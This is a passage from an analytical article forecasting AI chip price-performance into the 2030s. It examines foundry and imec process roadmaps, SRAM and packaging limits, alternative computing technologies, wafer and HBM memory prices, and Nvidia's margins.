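In the better measurements, AI chips' performance per dollar of purchase price grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, with 1.4 as a reasonable middle estimate. The 49% a year in Epoch AI's August study is the best record of what buyers received, but about nine percentage points come from one chip's extra 4-bit speed. The 41% a year for 16-bit numbers over two decades doesn't have this problem, though it includes the arrival of Tensor Cores. Without such jumps, growth in the 2030s would probably be nearer the bottom of the range than the top. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that past rates will continue, because shorter numbers and multiple pieces of silicon per chip are short-term solutions.

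The range leaves out buildings, power equipment and most of the network, whose prices may not follow chip prices. It also leaves out chip rental prices, which matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic than purchase prices do. Rental prices rose in 2026 even as chips improved.

For running models, 1.4 has been too low recently, since the step from the H200 to the GB300 brought about five times as much agent capacity per dollar. However, a single step doesn't establish a trend, and Epoch AI expects slower growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Vera Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300 per chip on the index, which would be about 1.5 times per dollar if the new chip costs 50% more.

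## What chip makers and foundries can still improve after 2030

Better manufacturing accounts for little of the recent progress in AI chips. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated how much different improvements had contributed to making a single Nvidia GPU 1,000 times faster at running AI models over ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more arithmetic at once, and 2 to sparsity. Moving from a 28 nm manufacturing process to 5 nm contributed a factor of only 2.5, or about 10% a year.

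Foundries' plans imply continued improvement at roughly the same 10% a year well into the 2030s. But changes to number formats and instructions, which together produced a 200-fold improvement, can add little more. Whether chips keep improving at the old rate depends mostly on what replaces those gains.

### Transistors until 2029

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "2 nm" or "A14" (14 angstroms, or 1.4 nm) no longer match any dimension on the chip. A new node lets designers fit more transistors into the same area and either run them faster at the same power or use less power at the same speed.

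The table takes TSMC's figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and Samsung's from Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Shares Plans for 2nm and 1.4nm Chips* (2023). Intel's figures for 14A come from its *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process and packaging technologies* (2025), and those for 18A are newer figures from the company.

| Step | Production | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
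|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2P to A16 | 2027 | 1.07 to 1.10 times | 8 to 10% higher | 15 to 20% lower |
| TSMC N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23 times | 10 to 15% higher | 25 to 30% lower |
| TSMC A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06 times | Not published | Not published |
| Intel 3 to 18A | 2025 | 1.3 times | Up to 18% higher | Up to 38% lower |
| Intel 18A to 14A | About 2028 | 1.3 times | 15 to 20% higher | 25 to 35% lower |
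| Samsung SF3 to SF2 | 2025 | 1.05 times | 12% higher | 20% lower |

TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and one every two years for AI chips. The next two for AI chips are A16 in 2027 and A12 in 2029. TSMC hasn't published figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects gains like those of A14 over N2.

A16's main novelty is backside power delivery. In older chips, electricity reaches the transistors through the same layers of wiring that carry signals, sometimes more than 15 of them. A16 brings it in from the back, which wastes less power and leaves more room for signal wires. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, suggests that this change accounts for most of A16's gains. The gain is largely a one-time one because chip makers can move the power wiring to the back only once, though they can still refine it there, as TSMC plans to do with A12.

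According to TSMC's newest figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), A14 will fit 23% more logic into the same area than N2P, the improved 2 nm process planned for mass production from late 2026. A14 is due to reach mass production two years after N2P, so the gain is 11% a year. Intel's step from 18A to 14A works out at 9% a year. Historically, the number of transistors in a given area doubled about every two years, or 41% a year.

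A14 fits 23% more circuits into a square millimetre than N2P, and each circuit can run 14% faster at the same power. A square millimetre could therefore do up to 1.23 × 1.14 = 1.40 times as much work, an improvement of 18% a year, but it would also give off 23% more heat. If designers keep the speed unchanged instead, each circuit uses 23% less power and the heat per square millimetre falls slightly.

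Energy efficiency improves faster than density. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC promises 2.3 times as much computing per unit of energy from A12 as from N3P. N3P reached volume production in 2025 and A12 is due in 2029, so the gain is about 23% a year, including improvements in circuit design. A developer that is short of electricity will benefit from the full gain, while one that is short of money will benefit mainly from higher density and speed.

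Foundries have often missed their dates. In 2023, Samsung planned to start making 1.4 nm chips in 2027, but Financial News (2026) now reports a start date of 2029. TSMC has moved its A16 process from 2026 to 2027, although it says that the process will be ready in 2026 and that customers will decide when volume production begins.

### Stacked transistors in the 2030s

The Belgian research institute imec publishes the most detailed public roadmap for the 2030s. Its main measure is the size of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers build logic circuits. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, so the density of logic is roughly proportional to

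*1 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)*

The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
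| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Density would rise about 3.2-fold in 12 years, which is 10% a year or a doubling every seven years. Almost all of the gain would come from shorter cells, because imec expects the gate pitch to stay at 42 nm from 2030 until after 2035.

To make cells that short, imec plans to stack transistors. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which today sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one lies on top of the other. imec has built working CFETs, and TSMC has used the design to make what it calls the smallest working memory cell of its type, according to Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*.

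Stacking transistors makes chips denser but not necessarily faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a ring of 15 simple logic gates, a standard test of transistor switching speed. At A7 the ring was only about as fast as one made with today's N2, and even that required changes to the gates. Further changes at A5 and A3 mainly keep the speed from falling. So from 2033 on, a square millimetre would gain the 10% a year from density and little or nothing from speed.

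The date could also slip again. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier imec roadmap in which CFETs would arrive with A10 in 2028, five years sooner than imec now expects.

### What new lithography machines add

Smaller cells need finer wiring, which depends on ASML's machines. The smallest detail a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of the range of angles from which its optics collect light. All EUV machines use 13.5 nm light. Standard machines have an NA of 0.33 and print details down to 13 nm, while High NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and print details down to 8 nm. A planned "Hyper-NA" machine with an NA of 0.75 would print details just under 6 nm. Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV* that ASML thinks chip makers will need it by around the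 second half of the 2030s.

High NA machines can also print some patterns in fewer exposures. Malik reports that Intel cut some from three exposures to one. But the machines are expensive, which is one reason TSMC won't use them before 2030.

High NA machines also print large AI chips more slowly because they have to print them in two halves and stitch them together. Their optics shrink the pattern on the mask eightfold in one direction, instead of fourfold, so a mask of the usual size covers only half as much of the wafer. Stitching slows one planned machine from 190 wafers an hour to 160, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In September, ASML (2026) and TSMC launched a joint effort to double the width of masks to 12 inches, which would remove the need for stitching. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033.

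These machines make imec's roadmap possible and may hold down its cost. They won't make density grow faster than 10% a year, because the roadmap already assumes them.

### Why on-chip memory holds AI chips back

AI chips also contain static random-access memory, or SRAM, which keeps data next to the circuits that use it. SRAM cells have hardly shrunk for years. According to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), TSMC's densest SRAM cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometres at N5, N3 and N2, and will take up less than 0.017 at A14. N5 dates from 2020 and A14 is due in 2028, so SRAM density will have risen about 24% in eight years, or less than 3% a year. An older estimate put N2's cell at nearly the size now given for A14's, so part of the improvement may have come earlier, but the eight-year total is the same.

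SRAM shrinks slowly because its cell is already about as simple as it can be. Each cell uses six transistors to hold one bit, and engineers have packed them tightly for decades. Much of the recent progress in shrinking logic has come from rearranging cells and removing spare wiring tracks, but an SRAM cell has few spare tracks to remove. Its transistors must also match closely to store the bit reliably, and tiny random differences matter more in smaller transistors.

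Suppose logic fills 70% of a chip and SRAM 30%. If logic gets 10% denser each year and SRAM 2.7%, the same design will need half the area after ten years, and SRAM will fill 46% of that area. The chip as a whole gets only 7% denser a year. Designers can leave out some SRAM, but then the chip has to fetch more data from slower off-chip memory.

Stacking chips offers a partial solution. Because SRAM is nearly as dense on an older process as on a new one, a company can put it on a separate, cheaper chip and reserve the newest process for logic. AMD's MI300X, launched in 2023, keeps 256 megabytes of cache in chips made on an older process than its computing chips. Moving SRAM off expensive silicon lowers the cost per operation, but a company can make that saving only once.

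The imec roadmap goes further by putting memory in the interposer, the layer of silicon that connects a processor to its memory. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) reports that imec expects the interposer's memory density to rise from 40 megabits per square millimetre at the N2 node to 300 at the A2 node in 2041. That is 14% a year, much faster than SRAM has improved recently, but imec doesn't expect this cache to move onto the interposer until A5, in the mid-2030s.

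### Bigger packages

Package size is growing much faster than transistor density. A lithography machine can print up to about 860 square millimetres at once, an area called a reticle, so anything larger must combine several pieces of silicon. TSMC (2026) now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 for 2028, with room for about 10 large computing chips and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. It expects to reach 40 reticles in 2029 by building a system on a wafer. Intel's packages grew from about 4 reticles in 2023 to more than 8 in 2026, and Intel plans more than 12 in 2028.

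TSMC also expects packaging and stacking to increase computing capacity 87-fold and memory bandwidth 34-fold within five years, according to Hardwareluxx. The increase in computing capacity works out to 2.4-fold a year, but part of it comes from using more silicon. A 40-reticle system holds 7.3 times as much silicon in one layer as a 5.5-reticle package, and stacked chips add more. Buyers pay for all that silicon, so a package that is ten times as fast because it contains ten times as many chips doesn't make computing cheaper.

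Growth in package size will also run out soon. The largest square that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer has sides of 212 mm and an area of about 52 reticles, only 30% more than the package TSMC plans for 2029. Larger rectangular panels could extend this limit, as could stacking more layers of chips, if engineers can cool them.

Making chips smaller does save some money, because smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect. In Ohara's example, a wafer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre holds 93 chips of 20 by 30 mm, of which 53 work. Making the chip 3% smaller in each direction, as A13 does, gives 98 chips, of which 57 work. By the same kind of calculation, cutting the original chip in two would raise the working share from 57% to about 75%, for nearly a third more usable silicon per wafer. In practice the gain is smaller, because companies already sell large chips with the faulty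 parts switched off.

Cheaper connections between chips help too. Intel estimates that an interposer eight reticles in size uses only 60% of the wafer it comes from, while the small silicon bridges that Intel embeds in the package use 90%. Intel sells the bridges, so it has an interest in the comparison. Like using smaller chips, switching to bridges is a one-time saving.

### Faster links between chips

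Links between chips lower costs when they keep expensive chips from waiting for data, which is partly why the GB300 runs agents so well.

TSMC and Intel plan to improve the connections between chips. TSMC is bringing optical connections inside the package, with production starting in 2026, and says they use half the power and have one-tenth the delay of optical modules plugged into a circuit board. In 2029 it plans to stack A14 chips with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacked N2 chips. Intel promises that its 18A-PT process will provide about nine times the bandwidth per unit of area between stacked chips, with early production in 2028.

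Engineers can keep speeding up chips by adding data connections for several more generations, but the gains will shrink as chips spend less time waiting for data. Eliminating the wait would double the output of a chip that waits half of the time, but would add only 11% to the output of one that waits 10% of the time.

### How much specialisation is left

Dally's factor of 12.5 for better instructions came from specialisation. Fetching and decoding the instruction for a simple multiplication and addition took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, which reduces this overhead to around 20% of the arithmetic energy. Removing the remaining overhead would save only about a sixth of the energy. Google had a similar one-time jump with its first TPU, which ran Google's models 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs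 of its time.

Designers can make chips more specialised. They can make separate chips for training and inference, as Google did in 2026 with its eighth generation of TPUs, or build the parameters of one model into the circuits, which would avoid most memory reads. But a chip that can run only one model loses its value when a better model appears. Cheaper chip design would make narrower chips more worthwhile, and TSMC says AI agents already make digital design three to five times as productive.

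### What Nvidia and AMD have announced

Chip companies' plans rely on all of these methods at once. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell, partly because it moves to 3 nm after two generations in the 5 nm family. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a larger version, Rubin Ultra, for 2027. It would have four large computing chips in a package instead of two and twice Rubin's speed with 4-bit numbers, so each computing chip would be no faster. Rubin Ultra would fit more computing power in a rack, but buyers would get more for their money only if each computing chip cost less or if they saved on networks and servers. Nvidia plans its next generation, Feynman, for 2028.

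AMD plans to move to a 2 nm process with its MI500 chips in 2027 and has advertised up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the 2023 MI300X. No four-year gain in transistors or packaging comes close to that, so the figure must come from comparing whole racks and using shorter number formats. This makes it of little use for forecasting price-performance.

No company has published detailed product plans for the 2030s. Public roadmaps support continued fast growth in the speed of whole systems until about 2028, but much slower growth in speed per unit of silicon.

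### Transistor size and the 2022 forecast of a plateau

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to calculate when transistors would stop shrinking. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all of the progress in GPU performance. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nm and that each core would always need a minimum number of transistors.

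In the model's median forecast, transistors would stop shrinking in 2030. Designers could then fit more cores into the same number of transistors until about 2033, when progress would stop. The full range for the plateau was 2027 to 2035, with peak performance of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers without Tensor Cores.

The best chips have already reached the bottom of that range. AMD's MI300X does 1.6 × 10^14 such operations per second, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming chip, does just over 10^14. Nvidia's B200 does only about 0.8 × 10^14, barely more than the H100, because Nvidia used most of the extra transistors for Tensor Cores. The B200 does about 100 times as many 4-bit operations per second. The forecast may therefore be right about the operations it covers but have little to do with how fast AI chips improve.

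The size limit in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model needs careful reading because it uses the names of process nodes to stand for transistor size, since the two had moved together in the past. Going by these names, the industry will reach 0.7 nm with A7 in 2033, the model's median date for the plateau. But the gates at A7 will be 42 nm apart, and imec plans three more nodes after it. The model also left out stacked transistors, which provide most of imec's later gains.

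Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also cite estimates that allow for more improvement. According to one, transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold from its 2021 level. At 10% a year, even a 20-fold increase would take 31 years, so slow progress will matter long before any final limit does.

### Heat and the cost of moving data

Heat is closer to being a limit today. A chip's power use depends on how many transistors switch, how often they switch and how much energy each switch takes. Until about 2005, the energy per switch fell as fast as the transistor's area, so denser chips were no hotter. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* dates the first slowdown in speed gains at fixed power to that year. Stacking makes the problem worse because two layers produce up to twice as much heat under the same surface. Engineers can stack memory on logic more easily than logic on logic because memory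 produces less heat.

Moving data uses a growing share of a chip's power. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that reading a 32-bit number from external memory took about 170 times as much energy as multiplying two such numbers. High-bandwidth memory uses much less energy, roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. But AMD's newest chips can read 23.3 terabytes a second, which at 4 picojoules per bit takes about 750 watts, more than an entire H100 uses. Smaller transistors help little, because the energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends mainly on the wire's length. Shortening the wires is therefore the best technical reason to stack memory close to logic.

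Conventional chips are still far from the theoretical limit on energy efficiency. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, chips would reach that limit in about 2039. If it grew by a factor of 1.2, they would reach it after 2050.

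### Optical, analogue, superconducting and reversible computing

New kinds of hardware might eventually avoid some of these limits. None has yet beaten Nvidia's chips at running large AI models.

Optical processors calculate with light. In 2025 the US start-up Lightmatter described one in *Nature*. It ran several well-known, fairly small AI models almost as accurately as ordinary chips do. It did about 65 trillion operations a second on 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with about 1.4 trillion per watt for an H100 using 16-bit numbers. Light carries data well, which is why optical links are already entering production, but an optical processor has to convert numbers into light and back, and it still needs ordinary memory.

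Analogue chips calculate inside their memory. They store a model's parameters as electrical resistances, and currents flowing through them carry out the multiplications. IBM showed in 2023 that a chip with 35 million such memory devices could run speech recognition at up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's B300 has since come close to that efficiency, reaching about 10 trillion per watt with 4-bit numbers, and it can run models thousands of times as large.

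Superconducting circuits, which operate close to absolute zero, switch with almost no energy loss. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor in 2020 and estimated that such circuits could be 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary ones, even counting the energy used for cooling. Their processor had about 20,000 switching elements, while a Blackwell chip has about ten million times as many transistors.

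Reversible computing recovers the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat with each switch. Circuits have to switch slowly to recover most of it, so the same work needs more silicon. The start-up Vaire Computing had its first test chip made in 2025, hoped to sell a processor for AI inference in 2027, and expected its largest efficiency gains to take another 10 to 15 years.

That trade-off matters because chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Nesov estimated that a Blackwell chip costs $55,000, including its share of the server and network. If it draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $7,000 over five years. A chip that needed no electricity would save only 11% of the combined cost, plus any savings on power and cooling equipment. To make computing much cheaper, a new technology would also have to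 deliver more computation per dollar of hardware.

Volume supply of any of the four new kinds of computing before 2035 seems unlikely, judging by how long more conventional improvements take. In 2024 imec demonstrated a working CFET with the back-side electrical contact that production chips will need, and it expects production around 2033. ASML shipped its first High NA machine at the end of 2023, and TSMC will start using the technology in volume in 2030. Both technologies had the whole industry's support and use the same basic circuits as today's chips. A new kind of computing would also need new design tools and software.

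### Whether Moore's law will surprise forecasters again

Many people have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported a forecast in an industry roadmap that shrinking transistors further would be uneconomic by 2021. In 2026, TSMC is making 2 nm chips and plans to make 1.2 nm ones. Nesov trusts the long-run hardware trend for much the same reason.

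But the failed prediction was partly right, because gate pitch has almost stopped shrinking. It is 45 nm in TSMC's 3 nm process, and imec expects it to fall only to 39 nm by 2038. Density kept rising because engineers found other ways to make cells smaller, and the 2016 report had already mentioned stacking as the likely way forward.

A later end to shrinking can also mean slower progress. In an earlier roadmap, described in eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*, imec expected the spacing of wires to reach its final 12 to 16 nm in 2030. The current roadmap puts that spacing in 2038. Shrinking will last eight years longer because each step takes longer. Predictions of a sudden end were wrong, and so were the roadmaps that scheduled CFETs for 2028 and Samsung's 1.4 nm chips for 2027.

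The strongest reason for optimism is that price-performance has kept growing about 1.4-fold a year even though manufacturing contributed little. If transistors add 10% a year in the 2030s, everything else has to add 27% a year to maintain that pace (1.4 ÷ 1.1 = 1.27). Memory, links and better design could plausibly add 10 to 15% a year for a while, for total growth of 1.2 to 1.3 times a year if silicon prices stayed the same. Reaching 1.4 would take another advance on the scale of Tensor Cores or 4-bit numbers, and none appears in the published plans for the 2030s.

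## What wafers, memory and profit margins do to the price of a chip

Price-performance growth of 1.2 to 1.3 times a year assumes that the price of silicon stays the same. But TSMC is raising its prices, and memory makers have raised theirs far more. Buyers get more computing per dollar of hardware only if a chip's price rises more slowly than its performance. A chip that does 40% more work and costs 40% more is no improvement by that measure, though it may save electricity and space.

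### What a transistor costs

Foundries charge by the wafer, so the cost of a transistor depends on how many working ones a wafer yields:

*cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × share of chips that work × transistors per chip)*

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,000 for each wafer used to make Nvidia's B200, and that about 60% of the pieces of silicon on it work. Each piece measures about 800 square millimetres, so roughly 65 fit on a wafer and 39 of them work, which makes the cost of each working piece about $436. A B200 uses two of them, with about 210 billion transistors in total, so its silicon costs just over $4 per billion transistors.

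If two successive processes yield the same share of working chips, the cost per transistor changes by the ratio of their wafer prices divided by the ratio of their transistor densities. Wafer prices are secret, and reports of them conflict. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report that a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000 and another that it costs $25,000 to $27,000, though both put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. Live in the Future (2026) puts the density gain from 3 nm to 2 nm at 15 to 23%. For the next step, to 1.4 nm, TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) reports a wafer price of up to $45,000, and TSMC puts the density gain at 23%.

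| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm to 2 nm, if 3 nm costs $20,000 | 1.50 times | 1.15 to 1.23 times | 22 to 30% higher |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, if 3 nm costs $26,000 | 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.23 times | Unchanged to 6% lower |
| 2 nm to 1.4 nm | Up to 1.50 times | 1.23 times | Up to 22% higher |

Epoch AI's own range for a 3 nm wafer, $17,000 to $22,000, supports the first row. The $45,000 in the last row is doubtful and best read as an upper limit, because HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives the same figure for A16, a different process.

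If an A14 wafer costs 1.5 times as much as a 2 nm wafer, a dollar of silicon buys about 7% less work, even though each square millimetre can do up to 1.4 times as much with A14's higher speed included. Customers would then be paying mainly for lower power use and for fitting more computing into one package.

### Whether transistors have stopped getting cheaper

For decades the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended with the 28 nm process, which TSMC put into mass production around 2012. Milind Shah of Google came to the same conclusion at an industry conference in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Each new process used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%, but Shah's chart showed it flat since 28 nm and slightly higher at 5 nm and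 3 nm.

Others doubt the data. Greg Yeric of ARM Research pointed out in a 2015 lecture that the graphs of rising costs all came from one consultancy's report, which used a model because foundries publish so little. Cadence, which makes chip design software, noted in its account of the lecture that Intel said its costs were still falling on schedule. PhoneArena wrote that a 50% price rise at 2 nm would make it the first major new process to raise the cost per transistor, which contradicts Shah's chart.

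A reader of Tom's Hardware compared two Intel desktop processors. One made at 32 nm had about 1 billion transistors and cost $450 in today's money, while a recent one has an estimated 14 billion and costs $420. These prices are weak evidence that transistors became cheaper to make, because a processor's price also covers design, packaging and profit. If the cost per transistor had stayed the same, the new chip's silicon would cost 14 times as much as the old chip's, which would still be less than $420 if the old silicon cost less than $30.

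Shah's evidence is the strongest, since Google designs chips that TSMC makes and should know what they cost. Yeric's objection is older and doesn't address this evidence. Or-Bach has an interest in the claim because his company promotes stacked chips as the alternative to shrinking transistors, but Google has no obvious interest in it. The cost per transistor has probably been roughly flat for a decade, and reported 2 nm prices suggest a rise is more likely than a fall. AI chips became better value over the same years because designers got more arithmetic out of each transistor.

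### What TSMC will charge in 2027

TSMC plans to raise its base prices by 5 to 10% at the start of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. The report attributes the increase to more expensive materials and equipment and the cost of building plants abroad. A TSMC spokesperson called the company's pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) adds that chief executive C.C. Wei has ruled out increases as steep as those of the memory makers. TSMC has told customers to expect a price rise every year through 2029, according to Mishra's *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026*.

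Customers who want more wafers than they forecast may have to pay another 10 to 15%, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. Their total increase could reach 25%.

More recent reports vary. In October, Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) cited a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that wafer prices would rise only 3 to 6% in January. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that in November TSMC and other foundries began notifying Taiwanese chip designers of increases of 10% to more than 20%. TrendForce now forecasts increases of 5 to 20% for foundries in general, but expects the steepest for small 8-inch wafers, which AI chips don't use. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says TSMC is also considering raising advanced packaging prices by up to 20%.

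TSMC's costs are rising. Its finance chief has said that factories in the United States cost four to five times as much as those in Taiwan, and AMD pays 5 to 20% more for chips from TSMC's Arizona plant. Equipment makers now take up to eight months to deliver, and TSMC reportedly placed this year's orders without demanding discounts as it usually does. But the surcharge of 10 to 15% on wafers beyond a customer's forecast reflects scarcity, because those wafers cost no more to make than the others. TSMC would probably have to drop it if factories had spare capacity.

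### Where the money for an accelerator goes

Wafer prices have little effect on what buyers pay for an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of producing one chip, which Nvidia sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000. The last column uses the midpoint of that range, $35,000.

| Part of a B200 | Amount | Share of production cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
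|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | About $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Logic, two large pieces of silicon | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Circuit board, power supply, assembly and testing | About $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | About $28,600 | – | 82% |

The loss from failed packaging is the least certain cost, at $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its final test, Nvidia can't recover the silicon or memory inside. The gross margin also has to cover research, software and sales, so it isn't all profit. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is about 73%, lower than on the bare chip, probably because most Blackwell chips are sold in racks whose other parts have lower margins.

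If TSMC charged 25% more for the B200's wafers and 20% more for its packaging, the chip would cost Nvidia about $500 more to make, or 1.4% of the sale price. A buyer might not notice that increase, but memory prices can have a larger effect.

### The memory shortage

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips. They have raised the prices of ordinary memory about fivefold since 2025, according to TechSpot. HBM prices moved more slowly because customers buy HBM under long contracts. But both kinds of memory are made in the same factories, and in early 2026 server memory began to earn more revenue per wafer than HBM. Memory makers therefore have less reason to make HBM unless its price rises too.

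Memory is about to make chips more expensive to produce. TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise 121% in 2027. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) reports that Samsung has asked for between $4 and $5 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest generation, compared with about $1.50 for the previous one. These are opening demands, so the final prices may be lower. At $4.50 per gigabit, or $36 per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes in one of Nvidia's Rubin chips would cost about $10,400, much more than Nvidia spent on an entire B200.

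Memory had already become the largest cost before these increases. Its share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic stayed at 13 to 14%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The 63% figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Chips now carry more memory, with 288 gigabytes in the B300 compared with 141 in the H200. Epoch AI also found that total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

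If the B200's memory became 2.2 times as expensive, the memory alone would cost about $6,400, as much as the whole chip previously cost to produce. Each packaging failure would also waste more money, so the chip's production cost would rise to about $10,800. These figures somewhat overstate the effect on the B200, because part of the 121% increase comes from customers moving to newer, more expensive memory.

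To use less memory, some chip designers are considering stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Each gigabyte would cost 10 to 20% more, because a shorter stack still needs the same base chip. Cutting memory by a third would therefore reduce its cost by only 20 to 27%. The resulting chip would have more FLOP/s per dollar but could serve fewer long conversations at once.

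Suppliers expect the shortage to last. SK hynix says demand will exceed supply until 2030 because factories take time to build and the chips are getting harder to make. TrendForce's forecast of tight HBM supply goes only to the end of 2027. Memory makers benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But customers appear to believe them, since some have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Supply is growing in China, where the memory maker CXMT has increased its output 18-fold in a few years.

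### Nvidia's prices and Google's costs

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. They pay for manufacturing plus the profit of partners such as Broadcom. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 show the difference, measuring performance as operations per second times bits.

| Chip | Price that Epoch AI uses | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Sale price | 1.00 |
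| Nvidia GB200 | Sale price | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | Sale price | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's procurement cost | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | Google's procurement cost | 5.88 |

The TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but only for Google, because customers who rent it also pay Google's margin. The procurement cost also leaves out what Google spends on designing the chip. If Google sold the chip and kept 60% of the price, the TPU's score would fall to 2.35, level with the GB300. A 47% margin would bring Trainium2 down to the same level.

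If a GB300 costs Nvidia a fifth of its sale price to make, as the B200 does, it would score about 11.7 at production cost, twice the TPU's score. Part of that lead comes from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, but the chip would still score about 7.5 at its 8-bit speed. Google's advantage therefore seems to come from paying less profit to others, not from a design that is cheaper to make.

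Google has already had most of the gain that cheaper Nvidia chips would bring to other companies, so a fall in Nvidia's prices after 2030 would help Google less. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, who can use them to bargain with Nvidia.

### How much falling margins could save

If four fifths of a chip's price is margin, computing could become much cheaper without any technical progress. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expected Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear before 2030. He thought this would cut the cost of data centres with Nvidia chips by 30 to 60%, depending on the GPUs' share of it.

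Nesov accepted 60% as an upper limit and calculated that it changes little over the long run. An H100 in a large data centre cost about $49,000, made up of $33,800 for the server, about $10,200 for networking, and about $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. If an extreme 90% of the server's price were profit, removing it would save about $30,400, or 62% of the total.

When a share *s* of the cost disappears, the same budget buys 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much computing. Hardware that improves by a factor of *g* a year would have delivered the same gain in

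*years saved = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g*

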